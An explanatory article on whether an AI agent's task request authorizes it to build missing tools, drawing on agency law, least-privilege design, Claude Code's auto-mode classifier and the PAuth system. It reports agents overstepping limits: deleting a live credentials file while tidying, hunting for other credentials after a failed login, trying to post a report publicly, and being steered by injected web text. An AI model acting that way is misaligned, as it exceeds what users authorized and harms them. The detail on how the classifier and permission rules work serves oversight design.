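# Implicit authorization: whether a task request lets an AI agent build new capabilities

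## What it means for an agent to build a capability it was not given

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software and can, for example, search a folder, run a program or send a message. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) borrows Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People give an agent whole tasks, and sometimes its existing tools are not enough to finish one. The agent may then be able to make or fetch what is missing. Lawyers, security engineers and model developers disagree about whether the original request already covers that extra step.

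### Offered tools and built capabilities

An offered tool is one that the developer or user gave the agent for its work. *How tool use works*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the developer describes each available operation and its inputs. The model reads the user's request and replies with a structured message that names an operation and fills in the inputs. The developer's application, not the model, carries out the operation and returns the result. This repeats, usually until the model gives an answer instead of another request. Pirch and colleagues give the example of a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent completes the task by calling its weather tool and then its spreadsheet tool.

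With tools that narrow, the developer has settled in advance nearly everything the agent can do. A command shell, the text interface through which a person types commands to a computer, leaves more open because one command can install software or run a program that an earlier command wrote. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the guide to a tool that offers Claude a common shell, includes an example in which a user asks the model to install a library, write a script that fetches a joke from the web, and run it. The model does this in three commands, and the script from the second is still there for the third. The user named every step in that example, but the same three commands would have worked if the user had asked only for a joke.

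An agent offered only a few tools can still do many things. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users that the terminal gives its coding agent "any command you could run". In Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK*, a 2025 guide for developers, an email agent writes code to download a PDF attachment, convert it to text and search it. Nobody offered that agent a PDF converter, so the converter is a built capability, meaning anything the agent makes or brings in that lets it do what its offered tools did not do directly. The word "directly" matters because one could argue that whoever offers a shell has offered everything a shell can produce. OpenClaw and similar open-source agents, studied by Pirch and colleagues, can go further by installing third-party add-ons from a marketplace or rewriting their own code.

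Developers can limit which shell commands an agent can run. The sample code in Anthropic's guide accepts only nine simple commands, such as listing a folder or printing a file. But the guide describes this check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and says the real control is isolating the whole session in a container or virtual machine.

### Permission and authority

An agent's permissions are what the computer system technically lets it do, while its authority is what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) has consented to. Authority doesn't depend on whether the system would stop the agent. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, noting that an agent may hold a valid token (a digital pass to a service) and still lack delegated authority for a particular request.

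In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of permission without authority. They casually asked coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth looked like an old backup but held the only copy of a live system's credentials. In one run, Claude Code deleted all five. The file system allowed this and the user wanted a tidier folder, but nobody had authorized deleting the credentials.

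Anthropic encountered the opposite failure while developing auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a second model, a classifier, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the engineers tried a classifier that saw the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages. That version let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it also blocked actions that users had authorized by plainly asking for them. The version Anthropic adopted also reads the user's messages, and it blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on employees' real sessions. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so a classifier often makes these judgements instead of the user.

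A shell creates a wide gap between an agent's permission and its authority. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a shell to run tests and search code. A developer who grants the shell for these tasks also lets the agent read any credentials stored in the shell's environment and open outside connections, whether or not the work requires either.

Qu and colleagues also offer a definition that shows where the difficulty lies. They write A for the set of actions that a prompt authorizes, "explicitly or implicitly". An action *op* is overeager if

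*op* ∉ A, and *op* either changes the environment or reads something on a list of sensitive items.

The environment includes files, running processes and network connections. Building a missing tool almost always changes one of these, if only by adding a small file, so how this definition applies depends almost entirely on what A contains. A user who types a one-sentence request and then steps away leaves A unspecified, whereas the benchmark fixes it in advance for each scenario.

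### Who has a say

Three parties influence what the agent may do. The model developer trains the model and sets rules for its conduct. The deploying developer builds a product around the model, chooses its tools and supplies its credentials. The user asks for the work. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, calls the deploying developer a "developer", while Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses "operator". One party can fill two roles. Anthropic both trains Claude and deploys it in Claude Code, and a hobbyist who sets up an agent on a laptop is both deploying developer and user.

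Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the deploying organisation prohibits, and that the organisation may expose tools which a given user has no right to use. For example, an accounts clerk may want a spreadsheet by noon and not care how the agent produces it, while the clerk's employer wants no unvetted software on its machines. The model developer also sets rules, which apply across many such organisations. *Our approach to the Model Spec* divides OpenAI's rules into defaults that users or developers can change and a smaller set of hard rules that neither can. The clerk and the employer are the agent's principals, since the agent does the task for them, but the model developer's rules limit what either can obtain from it.

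### Forty invoices

Suppose a user asks an agent to turn 40 scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. The agent works in a project folder on the user's computer, with a shell and access to files. It has no tool for extracting text from images, and its tools return only text, so the model cannot look at the scans itself. The user has not said how to do the task. The agent might do any of the following.

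1. Write a throwaway script. The script passes each scan to a recognition program that happens to be on the machine already and copies the results into the spreadsheet. This adds one file to the folder, and if the agent deletes it afterwards only the spreadsheet remains. If the machine has no such program, a script could send the scans to an online service instead. The folder would look the same at the end, but a company the user never chose would have received the invoices.

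2. Install a declared package, which is a software library already listed in the project's own dependency file. Somebody on the project chose this code, and it merely happens to be absent from this machine. The library's files stay after the task, where the project expects to find them. Anthropic's auto mode makes an explicit exception for installations of this kind.

3. Install an undeclared package inside the project. The files may land in the same place as a declared package's would, but nobody on the project chose the code, which now runs with the agent's access to the user's files. The package stays until someone removes it. If the agent also adds it to the dependency file, colleagues will install it too the next time they set up the project.

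4. Install recognition software system-wide with administrator rights. This changes the computer for everyone who uses it and can alter components that other programs rely on. Pirch and colleagues describe how Unix-type systems let a user raise their privileges temporarily for one job, through a command called sudo. The privileges lapse when the job ends. The software does not go away with them.

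5. Start a second agent on part of the files. A second agent with the same tools cannot read the scans either, so this adds speed and leaves the missing ability missing. It uses more computing and may change little on disk beyond its share of the results, though the second agent can build things in its turn. In Claude Code the first agent receives only a summary of what the second one did. There is also a problem of authority. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in the place where a user's message would normally stand, so the work looks fully authorized from the inside. For that reason Anthropic's classifier checks the handover before it happens.

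6. Leave a scheduled helper that runs after the task ends. On many systems this would be a cron job, a command that the computer repeats at set times, here perhaps to convert new invoices every night. It adds an entry to the scheduler and a script for that entry to run, and both remain. The helper goes on reading the folder and writing to the spreadsheet when the user may have forgotten the whole affair. Anthropic's default block rules put cron jobs in the same group as disabled logging, among changes that make a system harder to monitor or defend.

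Sometimes the purpose of a request is to create lasting code. Anthropic's guide to building agents also includes a hypothetical email agent whose users set rules for incoming mail. Those users want code that runs on each new message, whereas the invoice user asked for a spreadsheet.

A computer's permission settings are a poor guide to how much a user would mind each of these options. On an ordinary office computer, installing system-wide software usually requires an administrator's password, while scheduling a nightly job under the user's own account often does not, though many users might mind the nightly job more. Ranking the options by how easily the user can reverse them gives yet another order. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can undo a bad edit, but those copies cover only file changes, and the user cannot use them to recall an invoice from somebody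 else's server.

One option can also lead to another through steps that can each look like a small addition. Some text-recognition packages, for example, only pass the image to a separate program that must already be on the machine. An agent that installs such a package may find that it also has to install the program, and that doing so requires administrator rights.

### Three views

On the implied-authority view, which borrows from the law on people who act for others, a request authorizes the means reasonably needed to carry it out. On the strict view, what the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic gives its auto-mode classifier this rule in almost those words. On the permissive view, which suits researchers who build tool-making agents, the agent may build what it needs inside a bounded workspace and needs consent only to go outside it. Such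 a workspace is a folder, container or virtual machine that limits what the agent's actions can reach.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an agent can infer what its user would accept. An agent that can do this wastes the user's time by asking before it writes every ten-line script, but without that ability, "reasonably needs" ends up meaning whatever the agent decided it needed. The views also differ on whether building a tool is different from taking any other step. Writing a program that reads 40 files may just be a faster way of reading them one by one, or it may deserve separate treatment because someone can run the program again later on other files. Each view also relies on some assumption about what users want, which can be checked by surveying people about what they would let an agent build without asking.

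## The view that a request carries the means it needs

People who delegate a job rarely list every step, and for more than a century courts have decided which unlisted steps the person doing the job was allowed to take. The resulting rules, known as the law of agency, give the implied-authority view its strongest support.

The standard American statement of these rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, completed in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. It isn't a statute, but judges often follow it. The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

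### Sections 2.01 and 2.02

Section 2.01 covers actual authority, the legal term for what the principal has consented to. An agent has actual authority to take an action with legal consequences for the principal if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from "the principal's manifestations to the agent" that the principal wants the agent to take it.

A manifestation is anything the principal says or does that conveys a wish. *Actual Authority*, part of an Open Casebook law textbook, gives the example of a bicycle shop assistant who reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, and buys a $5 cup on the owner's account. The assistant probably has no authority to do this, because the belief came from the magazine and not from the owner, though the textbook leaves open whether hiring someone as an assistant already conveys such a wish. A language model's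 general knowledge of what users tend to like resembles the magazine, since it doesn't come from the principal either.

The belief must be both real and reasonable. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the Institute's official comments, under which authority is missing if the agent "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed" that it covered the act. So an agent who doubts that the principal would agree cannot rely on the fact that a more confident colleague would have gone ahead. An agent who sincerely misreads a plain instruction also lacks authority.

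The time of acting matters because even a detailed instruction leaves the agent some decisions to make when it acts. Desai and Riedl explain that if the agent's decision was reasonable at that time, the principal is bound by it and can only regret having left so much discretion. But under section 3.09, authority ends, even partway through a job, once the agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. An agent that starts a small installation and finds that it will alter files shared by the whole office would have to reconsider whether the principal would still agree.

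Section 2.02 defines the scope of an agent's authority. Its first paragraph covers acts that the principal has designated or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), another lesson from the same textbook, divides this authority into express authority, for what the principal directed in words, and implied authority, for what is necessary or incidental to those directions.

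Under the second paragraph, if the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning counts, even if an outsider would understand it differently. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty to serve the principal's interests loyally.

The third paragraph applies a similar standard to the principal's objectives. The agent's idea of the goal has to fit what the principal conveyed and the circumstances when the job began, so an agent can't expand its authority by expanding the goal. The user who asked for 40 invoices in a spreadsheet didn't ask for a better invoicing system, even if one would be useful.

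### From the socket to the laboratory

Open Casebook introduces the scope of authority with a car repair. One person asks another to fix the brakes, and the textbook asks whether the owner has to authorize the half-inch socket and the direction in which to turn it, whether the repairer may order the parts, and whether the repairer may open a research laboratory to develop new braking technology. Section 2.02 makes the answers fairly easy. The repairer needs no separate permission to use the socket or order the parts, but the job doesn't include permission to open a laboratory.

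The series is a good legal analogy for building a capability. The socket is a way of using what is already in the workshop. New parts come from outside and cost the owner money, but the repairer can't finish without them. The laboratory might well produce working brakes, and the repairer might sincerely think it the best approach. But the request doesn't authorize it, because no reasonable person would take "fix the brakes" as a wish for a laboratory, given how much it costs, how long it takes and that it would remain after the repair was done.

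Two of the textbook's other examples resemble the one about the parts. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. Paul hires an auctioneer named Adam to sell his hand-painted figurines, and Adam may accept bids although Paul never mentioned them. Adam then agrees to buy some first-edition gaming books for Paul, and may sign a purchase agreement. But Paul doesn't know that the seller is someone who bullied him at school, or that the seller has added a clause sending any claims about the bullying to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Adam has no authority to sign that version, because Paul's wish to own the books doesn't suggest that he wants to give up his unrelated right to take those claims to court.

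Open Casebook takes these facts from a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina*. A tax and estate planning attorney signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form, and the court held that the attorney lacked authority. California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Harrod v. Country Oaks Partners, LLC* (Jenkins, 2024). A man had appointed his nephew to make health care decisions for him. The nephew signed one contract that secured a place in a nursing facility and a second, optional one that sent disputes to arbitration. According to Justia's summary, the court held that signing the second contract was not a health care decision, so the facility could not enforce it. The ruling depended on how a California statute defines such decisions, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy explains, so it supports the general rule only by analogy.

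In both cases the extra document arrived with something the agent was trying to obtain. Software often comes with similar terms. An agent that accepts a licence or opens an account to read some invoices may commit the user to obligations that have little to do with that task.

### Custom and consequences

Trade custom can widen an agent's authority a good deal. Crespi (2005), in *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority by the Restatement (Third)*, quotes the previous Restatement (1958), under which authority may follow from the words used, from customs and from the relations between the parties. Desai and Riedl cite a Texas case, *Castillo v. Case Farms*, in which an agent had authority to recruit and hire workers for a chicken-processing plant in a remote place. The court held that this included authority to arrange the workers' housing and transport, since an express task brings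 with it "all things proper, usual, and necessary". This is about the best precedent for the implied-authority view, because the recruiter lacked something the job needed and could arrange it without being asked.

Custom can also bind a principal who did not want to follow it. In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott recounts *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, in which a record company hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with its recordings. The company had told its agent to offer fees that depended on each recital's revenue. The agent instead promised unconditional fees, which were standard for recitals, and the court held the company to them. The agent had apparent authority, a doctrine that protects outsiders who reasonably rely on how a principal has presented its agent, even if the principal never consented to the terms. Cases like *Kidd* are therefore an uncertain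 guide to what a user has consented to.

An argument from custom can also fail. Country Oaks (2023), the nursing facility's brief in *Harrod*, argued that virtually all health care facilities ask for an arbitration agreement at admission. The practice may have been that common, but it didn't give the nephew authority to sign the agreement.

Serious consequences narrow what a request can reasonably be read to authorize. Sections 2.01 and 2.02 do not explicitly mention cost or risk, but a reasonable person considers both. If the bicycle shop owner does ask for a coffee, the assistant may buy one, but probably may not buy a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account, even though the machine would serve the owner's goal more thoroughly by providing good coffee every day.

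An agent has more room to infer authority when the sums are smaller. Desai and Riedl imagine an employer who, at three in the afternoon, tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then gets on the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do so, given the urgency, the lack of direction and how commonly people use that courier. An AI agent whose user has stepped away is similarly unable to ask.

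Courts may require an agent to ask before taking a step that affects the principal's rights. In *Blanton v. Womancare*, a 1985 California case excerpted on the legal research site Alexi, the court held that a lawyer hired to fight a case in court has no apparent authority, merely from being hired, to agree to arbitration instead. The client has a right to be consulted first, particularly because the change has substantial consequences. The lawyer could have claimed to be pursuing the client's objective, since arbitration would also have been a way to resolve the dispute, but the court treated the choice as the client's.

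### Subagents and later approval

Under section 3.15, a human agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent, someone who performs part of the work the agent took on. The agent remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The section does not require this authority to be express, so a request can presumably imply it, as it can imply other means. A person who agrees to clear out a warehouse may well be entitled to bring help, but someone who commissions a portrait expects the painter they chose to paint it.

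Principals can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the 1958 definition that Crespi quotes, the principal affirms an earlier, non-binding act that someone did, or claimed to do, on the principal's account, and the law then treats the act "as if originally authorized". Ratification gives limited help to the implied-authority view because it presupposes that the agent lacked authority at the time. If a user discovers an unfamiliar package and decides to keep it, the law backdates that approval, but the package has already run with access to the user's files.

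Approval also means little if the principal doesn't know what happened. Under the Institute's section 8.06, the principal's consent excuses an act that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty, but only if the agent has acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. By the same reasoning, a user who types "thanks" on receiving the spreadsheet has not approved a nightly job that the agent never mentioned. But if the user has seen and accepted several installations of one kind, the agent has better grounds for believing that the user would accept the next, because the earlier approvals have become part of the relations between the parties.

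### The six options

Section 2.02 joins "necessary" and "incidental" with "or", so either is enough, provided the agent's understanding of the request is reasonable. (Open Casebook at one point writes "and", which would make the rule much narrower.) An act is necessary if the agent can't finish the task without it, and incidental if it ordinarily goes along with the work. The two terms apply to the invoice example roughly as follows.

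| Option | Necessary? | Incidental? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwaway script using a program on the machine | Yes, or something very like it | Yes | Authorized |
| Throwaway script sending scans to an online service | Only if nothing local can read them | Doubtful | Ask first |
| Declared package | Only if nothing already installed will do | Yes | Authorized |
| Undeclared package inside the project | Possibly | Depends on local practice | Disputed |
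| System-wide software with administrator rights | Possibly | Rarely | Ask first |
| Second agent | No | Possibly | Depends on authority to delegate |
| Scheduled helper | No | No | Not authorized |

The throwaway script is like the half-inch socket, a means the task needs. No particular script is necessary, since the agent could write it in several ways. But any of three couriers could have carried the document, and nobody thinks the assistant therefore lacked authority to choose one. The task requires some step of this kind, and the agent may choose a sensible version of it.

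Sending the scans to an online service is harder to justify, even when the machine has no recognition program and the service could read them immediately. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to pass on the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or those of a third party. Here the agent would be acting for the user's purposes, so that rule doesn't settle the question. The agent must again consider how a reasonable person would understand the request, given that invoices can contain bank details, customers' names and prices that a business would rather keep private.

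Installing a package declared in a project's dependency file can be "incidental" to a task without being "necessary" to it. Suppose the machine already has a crude recognition program that would do the job slowly. The agent could then finish without the package, but installing declared packages is an ordinary part of working on the project. The file also gives the agent notice of the project's choice, which is the kind of fact a reasonable agent considers under the second paragraph of section 2.02.

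The reverse can be true of the undeclared package, which may be the only thing that can read the scans and still be unusual in an office where the employer vets all software. A programmer working alone might consider installing it routine. Adding the package to the dependency file is a further step, and it is hard to call that step either necessary or incidental when the user wanted one spreadsheet.

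If necessity were enough to authorize system-wide installation, the worst-equipped agent would have the widest authority. An agent with almost no tools may be unable to read a single invoice without using administrator rights to install software, which becomes "necessary" because nobody equipped the agent for the work. The phrase about the agent's reasonable understanding prevents this, because a reasonable agent also knows that it can stop and report that it has no way to read the scans. The user may also lack the authority to approve the installation. A clerk whose employer doesn't allow staff to install software can hardly give an agent that right by asking for a spreadsheet.

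A second agent isn't necessary in this example, since it would lack the same ability that the first agent lacks. Splitting a pile of files between helpers may be ordinary enough to count as incidental, but section 3.15 also requires authority to delegate. If a product openly offers a tool for creating second agents, that is good evidence that at least the deploying developer has granted this authority.

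The scheduled helper raises the same problem as the research laboratory, on a smaller scale. It takes little effort to set up, but it keeps running after the job is done and serves a goal the user never expressed. If the user had asked the agent to keep the spreadsheet current, the objective would have been different and the request would have authorized the helper.

### Whether a program can be an agent in law

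All of this law concerns persons, and a computer program is not one. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) as its Reporter, explains that a program can't be a principal or an agent at common law because it can't hold legal rights or owe obligations. In DeMott's account, it is an instrument of the person who uses it, like a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts that nearly all US states have adopted, uses the phrase "electronic agent", but its official commentary likewise describes such an agent as a machine and the tool of whoever uses it.

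In strict law, then, the question of whether an AI agent had actual authority to install a package doesn't arise, because the user, or perhaps the deploying developer, acted by means of a tool. An employer may escape liability when an employee commits a wrong outside the scope of the job, on what lawyers call a frolic of his own. DeMott explains that a user has no such escape when a program malfunctions, even if neither the user nor the designer expected the malfunction.

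In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley treats the use of an agent as a kind of technology that lets a person do more than they could alone. Dalley argues that someone who chooses to use it should bear the foreseeable consequences, since they also keep the benefits. The argument applies readily to software, but it concerns who should bear a loss. A principal can foresee an act, and have to pay for it, without having consented to it. So even if a user must pay for an installation that goes wrong, their request may not have permitted it.

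Agency law also has a gap in its coverage. Dalley considers it essential to agency that the agent deals with a third party in some way. Ordering brake parts and accepting an online service's terms both involve a third party, but turning a socket or writing a script that stays in the user's folder doesn't. Agency law has therefore had the least reason to draw fine distinctions about the kind of building that AI agents do most often.

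### What the analogy lacks

Some recent commentators have nonetheless urged taking the word "agent" in its full legal and social sense when applying it to AI. Desai, a professor of business law, and Riedl, a computer scientist, think this is a mistake. In their view, software can't consent to a relationship with its user and doesn't fear penalties, so the mechanisms that keep human agents within bounds don't work on it.

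Loyalty is one of those mechanisms. The duty to act for the principal's benefit is supposed to remove the need to list everything the agent may or may not do, which is why the law can leave implied authority so open. *AI Agents and the Law*, a 2025 conference paper by Riedl and Desai, describes how this can fail with software. A user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has an arrangement with the seller. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. A similar conflict could arise when an agent builds a capability, for example if it sent the invoices to its deployer's paid recognition service when a free program on the machine would have done as well.

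A human agent may also have to pay for a mistake. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who is authorized to spend up to $100 on overnight delivery and spends $150. The agent may have to make up the $50. If the agent had stayed within their authority and paid out of pocket, the principal would have had to reimburse them. Both rules give a human agent a reason to read instructions carefully. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the $50 comes from the user or from a company that agrees to cover it.

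The loss of shared custom is perhaps the most serious of these differences for built capabilities. When a recruiter arranges housing or an auctioneer accepts a bid, the principal usually knows the trade or has at least chosen someone who works in it. An AI agent may follow the habits of programmers while its user is an accounts clerk who has never installed a package. Both could act reasonably by the standards of their own fields and still disagree about what the request included. Relying on custom also risks circularity, because if developers release many agents that install packages unasked, the practice becomes usual, and defenders of the next agent can cite it as evidence that users consented.

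### Using the test for design

Desai and Riedl reply that one can use agency law without applying it directly. They treat it as a specification that lists harms for engineers to avoid and goals to meet, and they leave liability to other rules. In an earlier paper, they explain why agency law fits this question well. Lawyers and computer scientists both face under-specification, because nobody can write down every acceptable way to carry out a task in the real world. Lawyers solve this with implied authority, which Riedl and Desai compare with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values when their stated objective is incomplete.

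A developer can apply the reasonable-person standard of section 2.02 without settling what a program believes. Before building something, the agent would have to identify what the user said or did that suggests they want it, check whether the step is usual in this user's setting and not merely among programmers, and consider what the user stands to lose. If any of these is in doubt, the agent should ask. Model developers have adopted similar language in their own specifications. Whether an AI agent can apply the test reliably is an empirical question, and agency law offers no evidence on it because courts have applied the test only to people.

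Desai and Riedl observe that a developer can require a program to inform its principal and leave it little room to disobey, whereas a human agent can keep quiet. A developer could therefore give an agent wide implied authority for small, reversible steps and require it to list everything it built or brought in. The user could then remove the package or knowingly approve it, which comes closer to ratification than thanking the agent for the spreadsheet.

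Desai and Riedl put much of their confidence in application programming interfaces, the fixed channels through which one program makes requests of another. An AI agent buying something online needs the seller's cooperation, and the seller can refuse an order that looks wrong. This works well for shopping and travel, their main examples. But an agent can write a script in the user's folder or schedule a job under the user's account without anyone else's cooperation. In those cases, the developer has to rely on the agent's interpretation of the request or put another check between the agent and the machine.

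## The view that only what the user named is authorized

The strict view is narrower than agency law, which lets an agent read unstated means into a request if the reading is reasonable. Under the strict view, the agent may do only what the user named, and anything it chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user agrees, even if most users would have agreed. Most people would find a human assistant who worked this way maddening, but security engineers have applied a similar rule to computer programs for half a century.

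### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists design principles for secure systems. The best known is least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. A program that prints invoices needs to read them, but it doesn't need to delete them or open the payroll. If the program is faulty or an attacker takes it over, the harm is limited to what the program can reach.

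Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is that a designer should start from no access and list the conditions for granting it, rather than start from full access and list what to forbid. The main difference is that the designer's omissions are easier to notice under fail-safe defaults, because someone whose work is blocked by a missing permission will complain, while a missing prohibition can go unnoticed until someone takes advantage of it.

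A defender of implied authority could also appeal to least privilege, since the principle allows a program whatever "the job needs", and the invoice job needs a way to read scans. But in the systems that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, a person works out the program's needs beforehand. On the strict view, a person should do the same for AI agents, even though they are the first programs that can plausibly assess their own needs.

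The strict view also takes the principle further than Saltzer and Schroeder did. Their glossary defines "authorize" as granting access, so a program that has access is by definition authorized. The strict view instead holds that an agent with a shell should act as if its access were no wider than the request.

### When a tool is missing

A tool can be missing because nobody thought of it or because somebody decided against it. Suppose two companies run the invoice agent without text recognition. At the first, whoever set it up expected invoices to arrive as ordinary digital documents. At the second, scans carry bank details, so the finance department handles them all in one vetted system, and the IT staff left text recognition out of the agent so that nobody would process scans elsewhere. The agent has the same tools at both companies, but a script that reads the scans would help the first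 and break the second's policy.

Written rules are the best evidence of whether a gap is deliberate. A setting that blocks a program, a line in the project's instructions or a remark from the user ("keep the scans on this machine") shows that somebody considered the question. Error messages help a little. If the computer cannot find a program, it probably never had it, but if it blocks the program from running, somebody chose or at least accepted that restriction.

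The agent's other tools are also evidence of whether a missing tool was left out on purpose. A developer who offers a full shell hasn't tried to list every permitted operation, so a gap means little. Six narrow tools and no shell do amount to such a list, and the developer may have meant to exclude a seventh. The kind of tool that is missing matters too. Few people would set up an accounts agent without considering whether it should make payments, so the lack of a payment tool is probably deliberate, whereas it is much easier to forget about scans.

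This evidence often will not settle the matter, and the strict view then relies on the consequences of each mistake. If the agent mistakes an oversight for a decision, the user has to send another message. If it mistakes a decision for an oversight, it undoes a safeguard, perhaps without anyone finding out. This argument is persuasive for a tool that moves money or sends documents out of the company. It is weaker for a ten-line script, because asking still causes a delay even though there may well be no safeguard to protect.

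Agents do make the second mistake. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent's login failed partway through a task, and it began searching the computer's settings for other credentials, which might have belonged to a different job. In another case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. In both cases the agent was still working on the user's task and had found a substitute for what had failed.

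### How Claude Code reads a request

Claude Code's auto mode applies the strict view. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat the agent's own choices as unauthorized, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of branches, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than permission to make the fix.

The engineers also remove the agent's own messages before the classifier reads the session. An agent trying to finish a task is a poor judge of whether the user has already consented to the next step, and the engineers worried that the classifier would accept arguments the agent might produce, such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier".

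Anthropic's current documentation gives a fixed order for these decisions. *Permission modes* covers the steps that sort actions before the classifier reviews them, and the configuration guide covers the order inside the classifier. Apart from a few special cases, the overall order is as follows.

1. Rules that the user or organisation wrote beforehand come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up an approval prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends allow rules so broad that they would cover almost any code.
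2. Claude can read files and edit those in its working folder without review, except for certain protected files.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which starts with its "hard deny" rules. Nothing the user says in the conversation overrides these.
4. The classifier then applies its "soft deny" rules, which block risky actions unless an exception or the user's own words clear them.
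5. Allow exceptions clear some of the soft blocks.
6. Explicit user intent clears the remaining soft blocks.

For the last step, the user's message must directly describe the exact action. Asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, which replaces a shared copy of the project's history with the agent's version, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The general remark "you can force-push" isn't enough either, because it doesn't identify the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the classifier blocks the next force-push unless the user gave standing approval.

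A user can restrict the agent with far fewer words. "Don't push" makes the classifier block every push, including those the default rules allow. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it. If the user said to wait for a review, Claude's belief that the review has happened doesn't lift the restriction. But the classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation, so it can lose one when Claude Code shortens a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

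The built-in hard-deny rule blocks data exfiltration, meaning the transfer of private code, credentials or similar material to an outside destination. It is stricter than the view that users authorize what they name, because the classifier blocks the transfer even when the user names it exactly. A user who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule makes more sense given that the user may be an employee and the data may belong to the employer. Organisations can add their own hard-deny rules for the same reason.

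The exception for declared packages belongs to step 5. The strict view can accept it with little difficulty, because a person did name the package, though in a file and perhaps months earlier. Agency law also allows the installation, but because it treats it as an ordinary part of the work. The two give different results for a package that is just as ordinary but missing from the file. The guide's summary of the default rules doesn't mention that case in general, but it lists two related blocks, one on downloading code and running it straight away, and one on installing from a public source when the organisation has its own.

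In practice, these rules are looser than the instruction behind them. Claude can create an unrequested file in the working folder because such edits skip the classifier. Anthropic's earlier engineering account also listed pushing directly to a project's main branch among the blocked actions, but the current guide allows it, so a user who makes the same request now authorizes more.

The classifier has the most trouble deciding whether something the user said covers the action. In a test, it let through 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, although it was much better than paid human testers at catching planted dangerous commands.

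### PAuth

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose PAuth, a system in which submitting a task "implicitly authorizes" the operations needed to carry it out faithfully. They presented a first version in March 2026 under the title *PAuth*. The system belongs with the strict view despite the word "implicitly", because the task authorizes only operations that follow from its text, down to the amount and the recipient.

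They criticize OAuth, the standard behind many of the screens that ask whether an app may access an account. OAuth grants permission for a kind of act, such as making transfers. A user who wants to send Bob $100 must either allow the agent to make transfers or abandon the task, and the bank never learns that the user meant $100 and Bob. A spending limit doesn't solve this. If the limit is $500 and the user asks the agent to pay $100, the limit still lets the agent pay $499, which the user didn't authorize.

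Sharma and colleagues compare PAuth to an escrow company handling a house purchase. The buyer signs one contract, and the company then pays the inspector, the seller and everyone else as the contract requires, without asking the buyer to approve each payment. Its authority ends when the sale closes. In PAuth, the task is the contract, and each website checks for itself that the agent is following it.

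In their main example, a user tells the agent to check the balance on the user's Citi credit card and, if it is more than $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from the user's Chase account.

1. The user signs the text of the task so that the agent can't alter it. The agent sends the signed text to Citi and Chase.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software, with no model involved, then extracts the part that determines the call this bank should expect. Sharma and colleagues call the result a natural-language slice.
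3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi's slice includes this call, so Citi answers with $1,200. It puts the figure in a signed "envelope", which records both the number and where it came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to make a transfer and attaches Citi's envelope. Chase checks the signature and compares the request with its own slice.

If *b* is the balance that Citi signed, Chase accepts a transfer of amount *x* only if

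*b* > 1000, *x* = *b*/4, and the money goes to the user's Citi card.

With *b* = 1200, the only acceptable amount is $300. If malicious text on a web page tricks the agent into trying to send $301, or to send the money to somebody called John, Chase holds the transfer and asks the user whether they want to make it. The user doesn't have to approve the $300, even though they hadn't worked out that amount themselves.

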